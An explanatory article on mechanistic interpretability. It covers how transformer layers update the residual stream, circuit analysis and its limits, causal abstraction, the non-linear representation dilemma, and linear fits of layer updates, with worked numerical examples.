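# Explaining how a neural network turns one layer's representation into the next

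## What a layer does, and what a list of important components leaves out

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. The intermediate results are vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and each layer computes new vectors from the previous ones. Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. Because engineers don't write the weights by hand, they generally don't know what procedure the network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover that procedure from the trained network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program.

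Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. At each layer, it holds one vector per token position, called the representation, or state, at that position. By the last layer, the state at the final position has to contain whatever the prediction depends on. Any explanation of the model therefore has to account for how one layer's states become the next layer's.

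### The transformer layer

The first state at each position is a stored vector for the token there, its embedding (GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the position). No later layer replaces this state outright. Each one computes something from it and adds the result. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the layer in two steps. With $h_t$ for the state at position $t$ as it enters the layer, and $h_t^{+}$ for the state as it leaves, the steps are

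$$m_t = h_t + \mathrm{Attn}\big(N_1(h_1),\dots,N_1(h_t)\big)$$

$$h_t^{+} = m_t + \mathrm{MLP}\big(N_2(m_t)\big)$$

The new state is the old state plus an attention output and an MLP output. The sum of these two outputs is the layer's update.

Only the attention term moves information between positions. An attention block has several heads working in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. For position $t$, each head computes a weight for every position up to $t$, passes the states at those positions through its own matrices, and takes the weighted sum of the results. A head is said to "attend to" a position when it gives that position a large weight. The block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs.

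The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Leaving out constant offsets, its formula is a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(z) = \sum_u g\big(z\cdot w_u^{\mathrm{in}}\big)\, w_u^{\mathrm{out}}$$

Neuron $u$ has an input vector and an output vector. The dot product measures how far the state points along the input vector. The nonlinear function $g$ is applied to that number, and the result scales the output vector. The simplest common choice for $g$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without $g$, the whole sum would amount to multiplying every state by the same fixed matrix, so the MLP needs $g$ to treat different states differently.

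$N_1$ and $N_2$ are normalisation steps, which keep the numbers in a workable range. LayerNorm, $N(z) = \frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}\odot\gamma+\beta$, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Llama 2 and similar models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Interpretability papers often drop the normalisation from their equations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does so on the grounds that for a fixed input the divisor is just a number, and the rest folds into the neighbouring weights. That is reasonable for one input, but across inputs the divisor changes with the state, so anything that makes the state larger weakens the next block's response to everything else in it.

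Elhage and colleagues gave the running sum its usual name, the residual stream. In their description, each block reads from the stream with a linear projection and writes back by adding a vector, so the state at any layer equals the embedding plus everything earlier blocks have added. This makes it easy to ask how much each block contributed to the final state, but helps much less in explaining how the block computed its contribution, because every added vector is a nonlinear function of the sum so far. Elhage and colleagues made the most progress by leaving out the hard part, the MLPs, and studying transformers of at most two layers. They called their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness of the work.

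### What a state contains

A single coordinate of the residual stream need not mean anything, because the model would behave the same if the stream were rotated and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it were rotated to match. MLP neurons are better candidates for units of meaning, since $g$ acts on each one separately, but many of them respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. Researchers therefore use features, which are directions in a representation that each stand for one unit of meaning. A feature's strength is the projection of the state onto its direction.

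A space of $d$ dimensions can contain at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store many more features than that by letting their directions overlap slightly, which does little harm as long as only a few features are active at a time. Barez and colleagues caution that for large language models this is still a hypothesis. Neurons with several meanings can arise without superposition, and the methods that rely on it can find interpretable features even when it is absent.

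The best known of those methods is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is a small network, trained separately, that rewrites a state $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, $h \approx Dz$. The columns of $D$ are the features, and the code $z$ holds their strengths, nearly all of them zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - Dz\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. An SAE describes a state. With one dictionary for the state before a layer and another for the state after it, a researcher has two inventories, and still no statement of how the layer got from the first to the second.

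### How circuit analysis works

Circuit analysis starts from a behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence correctly, and looks for the parts of the network that produce it. Its basic experiment is ablation, which replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head, with something uninformative and measures how much the behaviour degrades. The replacement can be zero, but experimenters often use the component's mean output over a reference set of inputs, because later layers may depend on that average.

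Activation patching is a more controlled version. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs: a clean run on the original prompt, a corrupt run on a prompt that lacks the information the task needs, and a third in which the experimenter swaps one component's activation between the two. Putting the corrupt value into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary. Putting the clean value into the corrupt run tests whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back. For the first direction the score of a set of components $S$ on an input $x$ is

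$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow\tilde h_S]})\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde h_S$ is the replacement value, and $M$ boils the output down to one number. A common $M$ is the logit difference, the gap between the raw scores of the right answer and a wrong one.

Researchers use scores like this, taken over many components or the connections between them, to pick out a circuit, a subgraph of the network that they claim is responsible for the behaviour. ACDC, an automated method, works backwards from the output and deletes every connection whose patching changes the metric by less than a set threshold, in absolute value. This takes a separate run of the model for each connection. Faster methods estimate all the scores at once from gradients. Some researchers draw the graph over learned features instead of heads and MLP blocks. The usual test, as *Data-driven Circuit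 Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) defines it, is to ablate everything outside the circuit and check that the model still shows the behaviour on the task's dataset. A circuit that passes is called "faithful". The same paper points out that this workflow assumes one mechanism handles every example in the dataset. The procedure doesn't check this assumption and has no way to return two circuits.

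These experiments show that a component is causally relevant, but not what causal role it plays. If overwriting a head ruins the answer, the head matters to the answer on those inputs and relative to that replacement value. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between the head's activity and the behaviour. But it is usually partial, since a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, according to Barez and colleagues.

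### A circuit for indirect objects

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best known circuit in a language model. It studies how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model scored the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average. A simple procedure for this task is to find the names, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

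The researchers worked backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces only what one head sends to chosen later components. They found three heads in the later layers that push directly towards the right name. Wang and colleagues then tested what these heads do, which a list of important components would leave out. The heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. When the researchers passed the state at a name's position through the output matrices of one of these heads, the name was among the top five predicted tokens in over 95% of cases, against under 20% for an average head. The researchers called them "Name Mover Heads" because they copy names. In earlier layers, four "S-Inhibition Heads" steer the Name Movers away from "John", and these depend on heads that detect the repetition. The signal from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers carries mainly the position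 of the first "John", and to a lesser extent the name itself.

The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, each with a role, so circuit analysis can produce more than a list. The researchers used the ablation scores only to decide where to look, and identified the roles through the extra experiments on attention weights and matrices.

With all other heads ablated, the circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference. That figure is weaker support for the circuit than it appears. Knocking out all the Name Mover Heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, which normally do something else, took over the copying. A smaller, cruder circuit scored about as well on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the full model behave differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original effect.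 They left the MLPs alone. Removing every MLP after the first destroys the behaviour, so those MLPs do something essential that the circuit doesn't describe.

### The same important neurons, two different functions

A layer with two neurons is enough to show what a list of important components can leave out. For an input number $x$, let neuron P compute ReLU($x$) and neuron N compute ReLU($-x$). One layer outputs P + N, which is $|x|$, so it discards the sign. Another outputs P − N, which is $x$ itself. The two layers therefore compute quite different functions. Suppose we now ablate each neuron by setting it to zero.

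| Input | P | N | Output of the adding layer | Output of the subtracting layer | Size of change without P, either layer | Size of change without N, either layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 3$ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| $x = -2$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The effect sizes also agree at every other input, even if one ablates both neurons together. A method that ranks or prunes by effect size, as ACDC does, therefore returns the same scores for both layers and, at any threshold, the same graph. The graph would be correct, since both neurons matter and both connect to the output, but it would leave out the sign of one output weight, which is the only difference between the two functions.

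Keeping the sign of the effect distinguishes these two layers. At $x = -2$, removing N lowers the adding layer's output from 2 to 0 and raises the subtracting layer's from −2 to 0. But signed scores still describe only the inputs at which they were measured. If we replace P with a neuron that computes ReLU($2x-3$), every signed score at $x = 3$ and $x = -2$ stays the same. At $x = 6$, however, the modified adding layer gives 9 where the original gives 6, and at $x = 1$ it gives 0 where the original gives 1. The effects at 3 and −2 don't determine these outputs, so predicting them requires knowing the rule the layer computes.

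With two neurons, anyone can read the rule off the weights. In a real model, the weights are just as open to inspection, but a human reader can learn almost nothing from them. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and the stream has from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. If the superposition hypothesis is right, each neuron also responds to a mixture of overlapping features. We know the exact formula for the layer, but we lack a shorter description that is still true of it.

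Circuits with different connections can also appear to perform the same function. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, a family of open research models, for a task in which the model has to repeat a token from earlier in the prompt. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits differed in their connections, yet a circuit extracted on rare tokens generally worked on common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The circuits appeared to do the same computation, but the tests did not cover individual token positions or features inside a component, so differences could remain there. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough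 to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could support several interpretations.

Some recent work tries to identify components' roles as part of the search for important ones. *S^3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) automatically sorts components into those that mostly pass information along and those that transform it, by measuring how much each component changes the similarities between token representations. The sorting carries over from task to task and doesn't depend on the researcher's subjective judgement, but it is very coarse. The label "functional" means that a component's output differs substantially from its input, but doesn't specify what function connects them.

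An explanation of a layer's update has to describe what the whole layer does to the state it receives, and how, including for inputs nobody has tried yet.

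## What an explanation of an update has to provide

Methods for explaining a layer differ a good deal in their mathematics, but nearly all of them fit one form. Let $F$ be the layer, $h$ the state that enters it and $F(h)$ the state that leaves it. (For attention, $h$ has to include the states at every position the layer can draw on.) An explanation supplies a description $p$ of the state before the layer, a description $q$ of the state after it, and a map $g$ from one description to the other that is simpler than $F$. The claim is then that

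$$q(F(h)) \approx g(p(h))$$

In words, running the layer and then describing the result gives roughly the same answer as describing the layer's input and then applying $g$ to that description. For instance, $p$ and $q$ might list the strengths of a few features before and after the layer, and $g$ might be a short set of rules for computing the second list from the first.

The equation alone rules out very little. It holds exactly if $p$ and $q$ leave every state unchanged and $g$ equals $F$, but then we learn nothing about $F$. It also holds exactly if $q$ and $g$ always return zero. So an explanation has to meet further conditions on the choice of $p$, $q$ and $g$, and on the states for which the equation must hold.

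### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out a general theory of when a simple model is an accurate simplification of a detailed one. Both are causal models, meaning sets of variables in which each variable has a mechanism that computes its value from the others. A neural network qualifies, with one variable per activation. Call the network $\mathcal L$ and the simple model $\mathcal H$. The theory's consistency condition is

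$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal L_I)\big)=\mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal H_{\omega(I)}\big)$$

Here $I$ is an intervention, which forces some of the network's variables to chosen values, and $\mathrm{Solve}$ returns the values that all the variables then take. The map $\tau$ translates the network's values into values of the simple model, and $\omega$ translates the intervention. If the only intervention is to fix the incoming state, and $\tau$ applies $p$ to that state and $q$ to the outgoing one, the condition reduces to $q(F(h)) = g(p(h))$.

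The full theory also requires the equation to hold for every intervention that has a counterpart in the simple model, including those that put the network into states no ordinary input produces. For a single layer, this means that if we pick a new value $v$ for the description, edit the state into some $h'$ with $p(h') = v$, and run the layer, we should get $q(F(h')) \approx g(v)$.

A small network from Geiger and colleagues' paper shows why this matters. It outputs the larger of two positive numbers $a$ and $b$. Three hidden neurons compute ReLU($a-b$), ReLU($b-a$) and ReLU($a+b$), and the output is half their sum. With $a = 5$ and $b = 2$, the neurons' values are 3, 0 and 7, so the output is 5. Geiger and colleagues reduce the network to a switch, which is 1 if $a \ge b$ and 0 otherwise, and a rule that outputs $a$ when the switch is 1 and $b$ when it is 0. They present this as an exact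 abstraction of the network.

The switch description is exact on ordinary inputs, but it fails the paper's own condition once we intervene on the neurons. Suppose we run the network on $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, where the neurons hold 0, 2 and 4. We then overwrite the values of ReLU($a-b$) and ReLU($b-a$) with 3 and 0, their values from the run on 5 and 2. (Swapping in values from another input is called an interchange intervention.) This changes the switch from 0 to 1, so the description predicts that the output will be $a$, which is 1, but the network outputs ½(3 + 0 + 4) = 3.5. Another description passes. It uses $d$, the sum of the two overwritten neurons, which on ordinary inputs is the gap between $a$ and $b$, and gives the output as ½($a + b + d$). After the swap $d$ is 3, so this description predicts 3.5, which matches the network. Both descriptions are right on ordinary inputs, but the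 network computes its output from the gap and contains no switch.

Real networks rarely match a simple model exactly, so the theory also has a graded version:

$$\mathbb S_{I\sim\mathbb P}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal L_I)),\,\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal H_{\omega(I)})\big)\Big]$$

$\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how far apart the two results are, $\mathbb P$ is a probability distribution over interventions, and $\mathbb S$ is a summary such as the average. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, the detailed model adds whole numbers and the simple model adds only multiples of ten. If we round each number down to a multiple of ten, the simple model is wrong by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more. This happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5 if all pairs are equally likely. A faithfulness score means very little without $\mathbb P$, because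 the average error would be 0 if every number tested ended in 0, and 10 if every number ended in 9.

### Causal relevance and causal role

Circuit analysis also uses interventions, but mostly to establish that a component is causally relevant. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to get from causal relevance to the component's causal role, which is the operation it performs.

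The effect of an intervention on one component can be hard to interpret because the rest of the system reacts too. When experimenters briefly silence a particular song region in a zebra finch's brain, its singing breaks down at once, but when they permanently destroy the region, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. The brief silencing had disrupted circuits further downstream, so its effect did not isolate what the region itself does. Similarly, other heads in GPT-2 small took over from the Name Movers, and the amount of such compensation varies from input to input.

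Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation first and then working out what should follow from it: where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay roughly the same. The network that finds the larger number is simple enough to try this on. With inputs 5 and 2, setting ReLU($a-b$) to 0 lowers the output, so the neuron is relevant. But the output should fall whether the neuron works as a switch or as a measure of the gap, so we can't use this test to distinguish the two. We can distinguish them by raising the neuron from 3 to 6. If it is a switch that is already on, the output should stay the same, but if it measures the gap, the output should rise to 6.5, which is what happens.

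Sometimes it takes two interventions to tell the possibilities apart. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, neurons in a motor area on both sides of the brain carried activity that predicted the movement. After researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to normal. After they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover by the end of the wait. The results suggest that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

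The paper offers principles and reports no new experiments. The principles help test a proposed role, but a researcher still has to come up with that role and the alternatives to it. Testing should be easier in a network than in brains, because an experimenter can set any activation in a network to an exact value.

### Four questions about an update

"What does this layer do?" can mean four different things, and the network that finds the larger number has a separate answer to each.

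| Question | Answer for this network |
|---|---|
| What does the layer carry forward unchanged? | The sum $a + b$, which is positive, so the ReLU leaves it alone |
| What function does it compute? | The larger of $a$ and $b$ |
| How do the weights compute it? | Two neurons with opposite input weights produce the gap, and output weights of ½ add half the gap to half the sum |
| Which known procedure does it carry out? | The formula $\max(a,b) = \tfrac12(a+b+\lvert a-b\rvert)$, and not a comparison followed by a choice |

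Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Someone could know that the function is "the larger number" and still guess the wrong procedure, as the switch shows. Someone could also know every weight and not notice that the function is a maximum. To show that a network carries out a known procedure, we have to show that it gives the same final answers and also that its intermediate values correspond to the procedure's and respond to interventions in the same way.

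Each transformer layer adds its output to the state it receives, so an explanation can predict the new state accurately and still contain nothing about what the layer added. For example, if the update is a tenth as long as the state, predicting that the layer does nothing gives a squared error of only 1% of the state's squared length.

### Accounts of one input and accounts of all inputs

The map $g$ may be valid for a single input or for every input the network receives, and the two are easy to confuse. Ablation effects at a few inputs don't determine the outputs at other inputs, as the two-neuron layers showed, and neither do responses to small changes. For example, $xy$ and $x+y-1$ both equal 1 at $x = y = 1$ and respond identically there to small changes in $x$ or $y$, but at $x = y = 3$ they equal 9 and 5.

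Attribution graphs, a popular kind of diagram, show how strongly each part of a network influenced each later part during one run. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide a small language model's weights into components and draw such graphs for several prompts, but they state that the graphs are not explanations of the model's computation. A full explanation would let someone compute the model's output. An attribution graph alone doesn't, because it records the strength of each influence but not the function that connects one node to the next.

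Even the strengths can be wrong, because Bushnaq and colleagues estimate them from gradients, which measure the effect of very small changes. When an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one position, a small change to its input hardly alters the weights, so the gradient is close to zero. Removing that input might still have a large effect.

Collecting accounts of single inputs may not produce a general account, as a counterexample from Bushnaq and colleagues shows. For each training example, one can invent a separate set of weights that gives the original model's output on that example, and treat all the other invented sets as irrelevant there. The collection reproduces the model's output on every training example and can be built without looking inside the model. But it is a lookup table, and it contains no information about how the model gets its answers or what it will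 do with a new input.

Their remedy is to require that accounts of different inputs can be combined. Suppose the set of components $S_1$ explains the output on $x_1$, and $S_2$ explains the output on $x_2$. With $f(x\mid S)$ for the model's output when it keeps only the components in $S$, the requirement is

$$f(x_1\mid S_1)\approx f(x_1\mid S_1\cup S_2)\quad\text{and}\quad f(x_2\mid S_2)\approx f(x_2\mid S_1\cup S_2)$$

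More generally, we should be able to leave in or remove any combination of the irrelevant components without disturbing the output. The lookup table fails this test because each invented set of weights would interfere with the examples it wasn't made for.

How strictly to apply this is an open problem. Even for a decomposition that most people would accept, a search through enough combinations can sometimes find one in which tiny, normally harmless interactions add up and change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they have no fully satisfying answer, but suggest requiring robustness to the ablations a researcher is likely to perform, on the inputs the researcher cares about. That seems sensible for practical work, but it means that a decomposition's claim to be a general account depends on how someone plans to use it.

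### Features of the activations and features of the model

One natural way to choose $p$ and $q$ is to study each layer's states in isolation, with a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool, and then look for $g$. This can find features of the activations, which summarise how the states are distributed, but miss features of the model, which are the quantities its computation uses.

The data can contain structure that the network ignores. Suppose a layer receives two numbers $x$ and $y$ and outputs $x + y$, and that $y = x^2$ throughout the data. The inputs lie on a parabola, which any good method for summarising them will find, but the layer doesn't use this relationship. If we feed it $x = 2$ and $y = 7$, a point off the parabola, it still outputs their sum, 9.

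A sparse autoencoder can also divide a representation into different units from the ones the layer uses. Suppose each state represents a coloured shape as the sum of a colour direction (red or blue) and a shape direction (square or circle), all of length one and at right angles to one another, and the next layer reads colour and shape separately. A dictionary with the entries red, blue, square and circle reconstructs every state perfectly, but so does one with the entries red square, blue square, red circle and blue circle. The usual penalty on the total strength of the active features is 2 for the separate entries and about 1.41 for the combined ones, because the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length one has length √2. Training will therefore favour the combined entries, although the layer never uses them as units.

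Individual activations can also be by-products of computing the value that the next layer uses. For example, ten ReLU neurons can together approximate $x^2$, and if the next layer uses only that value, it takes one particular weighted sum of the ten activations. The activations alone don't show which weighted sum that is. We can find it in the output weights here, but in a large MLP, where thousands of such computations may share the same neurons, looking at the weights would not be enough.

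Hu and colleagues make a related distinction between the information an experimenter can decode from a representation and the information later computation uses. Experimenters can decode the category of a viewed object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Language models likewise encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require.

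Defenders of sparse autoencoders have reasonable replies. If the dictionary contains "red square" and "red circle", a researcher can add up their effects to recover the effect of "red". Knowing that a model represents red squares is useful even if it stores the colour and the shape separately. A researcher can also check which features affect the output and discard structure that the model ignores.

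But these replies would also justify using raw neurons. The neurons contain all the information in the state, with no reconstruction error, and one could in principle recover the right features by studying what later layers do with them. The decomposition was supposed to recover those features itself. The defenders can fairly answer that features are much easier to read than neurons, which may be enough for monitoring what a model is representing. For explaining an update, though, the critics have the better argument, because $p$ and $q$ are meant to make $g$ simple, and one can't know whether they do without looking at what the layer computes.

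### The non-linear representation dilemma

If the features that a fixed method finds may be the wrong ones, it is tempting to allow $p$ and $q$ to be anything at all and to search for whatever makes the equation true. But that freedom makes the equation worthless. Suppose $F$ never sends two different states to the same place, so that we can undo it. Choose any description $p$ and any rule $g$, however absurd, and define

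$$q(s) = g\big(p(F^{-1}(s))\big)$$

Then $q(F(h)) = g(p(h))$ for every state. The description $q$ has simply undone the layer and carried out $g$ itself.

Causal abstraction normally takes the network's actual answer as the final description, so an explanation can't redefine the output. It also tests the explanation under interventions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that these requirements are not enough.

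The proof concerns alignment maps, which are invertible functions that rewrite a layer's state in new coordinates. Each variable of the proposed algorithm is assigned its own block of coordinates. To intervene on a variable, the experimenter applies the map to the state, replaces the variable's block with its value from another input, inverts the map, and runs the rest of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these trials in which the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap.

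The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different states, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
4. The network has room to lay out the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly for some choice of alignment maps. Roughly, each state identifies its input, so the map can place the algorithm's variables wherever they are needed. After variables are swapped, the inverse map can send each new combination to a state that yields the required answer. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding. They concede that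 the third can fail in theory, because the final layer of a language model may be too narrow for every token to be a possible top prediction.

An existence proof doesn't show that anyone could find such a map, so experiments tested whether training could produce one. One experiment used a three-layer network, with 16 neurons per layer, that had learned to detect when the vectors match in both of two pairs or in neither. With linear alignment maps, accuracy for two plausible algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the relevant variables are no longer there. The drop disappeared with non-linear maps. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

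The other test used the indirect object task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. These models can't do the task, which breaks the theorem's fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover this result. Random weights can hardly contain an algorithm for choosing the right name, so the alignment map must have supplied it.

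An algorithm that starts by copying one input vector stayed near 50% accuracy with every kind of map, apparently because the maps were too small. More importantly, accuracy was low on the indirect object task when the training and test sentences used different names. The perfect scores therefore depended on the test names appearing in the training data, and stricter test data would have revealed this.

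Both linear and unrestricted maps can mislead. Linear maps can miss quantities that networks encode non-linearly, and there is good evidence that such quantities exist. Unrestricted maps can fit almost anything, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled compromise between accuracy and complexity. They observe that the accuracy of linear maps followed the 410-million-parameter model's own accuracy fairly closely as it learned the task. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but the researchers say they can't justify that intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may be learning part of the task.

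This is a strong argument against treating a high interchange score as proof, but an explanation should still have to satisfy causal abstraction. We should also count $p$ and $q$ as part of the explanation, since some of the non-linear maps had ten layers, more than the three-layer network they were meant to explain. Fitting the same maps to an untrained network is a useful check. If they fit it just as well, we can't infer anything from the fit about what the trained network learned.

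### Shorter descriptions, but of what

Most methods favor short explanations, but they measure the length of different things. Bushnaq and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders as a way to find a short description of the activations on each input. Their own method is designed to find a short description of the weights that matter on each input. They ultimately want a short description of the computation, which is different from both.

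The coloured shapes show how a shorter description of the state can lead to a longer description of the update. With ten colours and ten shapes, a dictionary of combinations describes each state with one active feature, while separate colour and shape features require two. But if the layer responds only to colour, its rule needs a hundred entries in terms of combinations and only ten in terms of colours.

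Bushnaq and colleagues say that the field has no principled, general measure of how simple a computation is. We also can't choose between accounts by brevity alone. "Compare the numbers and pick the larger" is arguably shorter than the formula with the gap, but it is wrong about the mechanism.

### Five tests

These arguments leave five things to check in any proposed explanation of an update.

1. Prediction on held-out states. The equation should hold for states that nobody used to choose $p$, $q$ and $g$. The new states should differ in a way that matters, with new names and not just new sentences about the same people. The prediction should also be clearly better than the guess that the layer changes nothing.
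2. Prediction under intervention. After an edit to the state, $g$ should still give the right result. The most useful edits are those for which rival accounts lead to different results.
3. Brevity. The length to count is that of $p$, $q$ and $g$ together, along with any list of exceptions, and it should be well below the length of the layer's own formula with all its weights.
4. Range of inputs. A claim should specify whether it concerns one prompt, one type of sentence or all text. A narrow account can be completely correct, but success within its range is no evidence about inputs outside it.
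5. Meaning to a reader. Someone could know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still have no idea whether it is safe to use, because that depends on what A and B are. The terms of an explanation have to refer to things a person recognises. One way to check is to give people the explanation without the model and see whether they can predict what the layer will do with new text.

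## Separating what a layer carries forward from what it adds

The simplest map to try as $g$ is affine, $g(h) = Ah + c$, with the same matrix $A$ and vector $c$ for every input. The descriptions $p$ and $q$ then leave the states unchanged. We don't expect an affine map to describe a layer completely, because the layer contains attention and a nonlinear MLP. But the fit shows how much of the new state follows from the old one by a fixed rule, which leaves less to explain.

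### Fitting a single map

To fit the map, a researcher runs the model on a lot of text and records the state $x_i$ entering the layer and the state $y_i$ leaving it, at many token positions. Least squares picks the $A$ and $c$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - (Ax_i + c)\rVert^2$$

For a state of 768 numbers, as in GPT-2 small, $A$ has 589,824 entries, which is enough to fit accidents of the sample. Careful studies therefore add a small penalty on large entries and score the map on positions they didn't use for the fit. The usual score is the explained variance. With $\hat y_i$ for the prediction and $\bar y$ for the average outgoing state, it is

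$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i\lVert y_i-\hat y_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert y_i-\bar y\rVert^2}$$

A perfect map scores 1, and a map that does no better than guessing the average state every time scores 0.

When updates are small, a prediction of the new state can score very high without explaining any of the update, because predicting no change is already nearly right. Suppose the states have length 10 and average to zero, and the layer adds a vector of length 1 in a random direction unrelated to the state. The new state's squared length is then 101 on average, and predicting no change gives a squared error of 1. That prediction explains 1 − 1/101, or about 99%, of the new state's variance but none of the update's.

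The remedy is to score the prediction of the update, $y_i - x_i$. This doesn't require a new fit, because the best affine map for the update is $(A-I)x + c$, where $I$ is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. The errors are the same as before, but we now compare them with the variance of the update. If $V$ stands for variance,

$$1-R^2_{\text{update}} = \big(1-R^2_{\text{state}}\big)\,\frac{V_{\text{state}}}{V_{\text{update}}}$$

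In the example, the new state's variance is 101 times the update's, so a map that explains 99.5% of the new state's variance explains only about half of the update's. Going from explaining none of the update's variance to explaining all of it raises the explained share of the new state's variance only from about 99% to 100%.

### Layers that look linear

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, reported scores in just this range. They collected the states before and after each layer in models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families, centred them, and scaled each set to a total size of one. For the resulting matrices $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$, their linearity score is

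$$1-\min_A\lVert\tilde XA-\tilde Y\rVert^2$$

which is the explained variance of the best linear map. It came out close to 1 in every model, and the paper's headline figure is 0.99. (The formula scores the map on the same states it was fitted to, so with fewer states than dimensions it would return 1 whatever the layer did.)

The title of Razzhigaev and colleagues' paper overstates its result, as the paper largely explains. Each layer's output is small compared with the residual stream, so consecutive states are nearly the same. When they subtracted the incoming state and scored only the update, linearity fell significantly. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) applies the linearity score, with and without the incoming state, to models that process images as well as text.

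In another experiment, Razzhigaev and colleagues pretrained small models with an extra penalty that pushed consecutive states to point in similar directions. The updates became less linear, which shows that similar states don't imply linear updates. They hypothesize that the models compensated for the enforced similarity with more nonlinear processing.

Another use of affine maps is to interpret a state from the middle of the model. The logit lens multiplies such a state by the unembedding $W_U$, the matrix that converts the final state into a score for every token. This works only if the middle layer already stores information along the directions that the output uses. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the readings are unreliable in early layers, and the method fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

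The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, first passes the state through an affine map $T_\ell(h) = A_\ell h + b_\ell$, with a separate map for each layer. Training adjusts the map until $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U T_\ell(h))$ is as close as possible to the model's actual output probabilities. The map is therefore trained to predict the model's output from the state, not to describe what the next layer does. Because it is affine, it also can't reproduce the nonlinear steps in later layers. As *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out, an attention head gets a low score under the tuned lens if its output favours the answer only after a later MLP has transformed it.

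### How much of an update a fixed map predicts

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, a single-author preprint, scores the update directly. He trained a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, fitted a matrix for each layer, and tested it on separate positions. With $\Delta_i$ for the actual update and $\hat\Delta_i = Ax_i - x_i$ for the predicted one, his score is

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i\big\langle\Delta_i,\ \hat\Delta_i/\lVert\hat\Delta_i\rVert\big\rangle^2}{\sum_i\lVert\Delta_i\rVert^2}}$$

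The numerator measures how much of each update lies along the direction the map predicted. The median over layers was 74%, so Oskin concludes that a fixed linear map accounts for about three quarters of what a layer adds.

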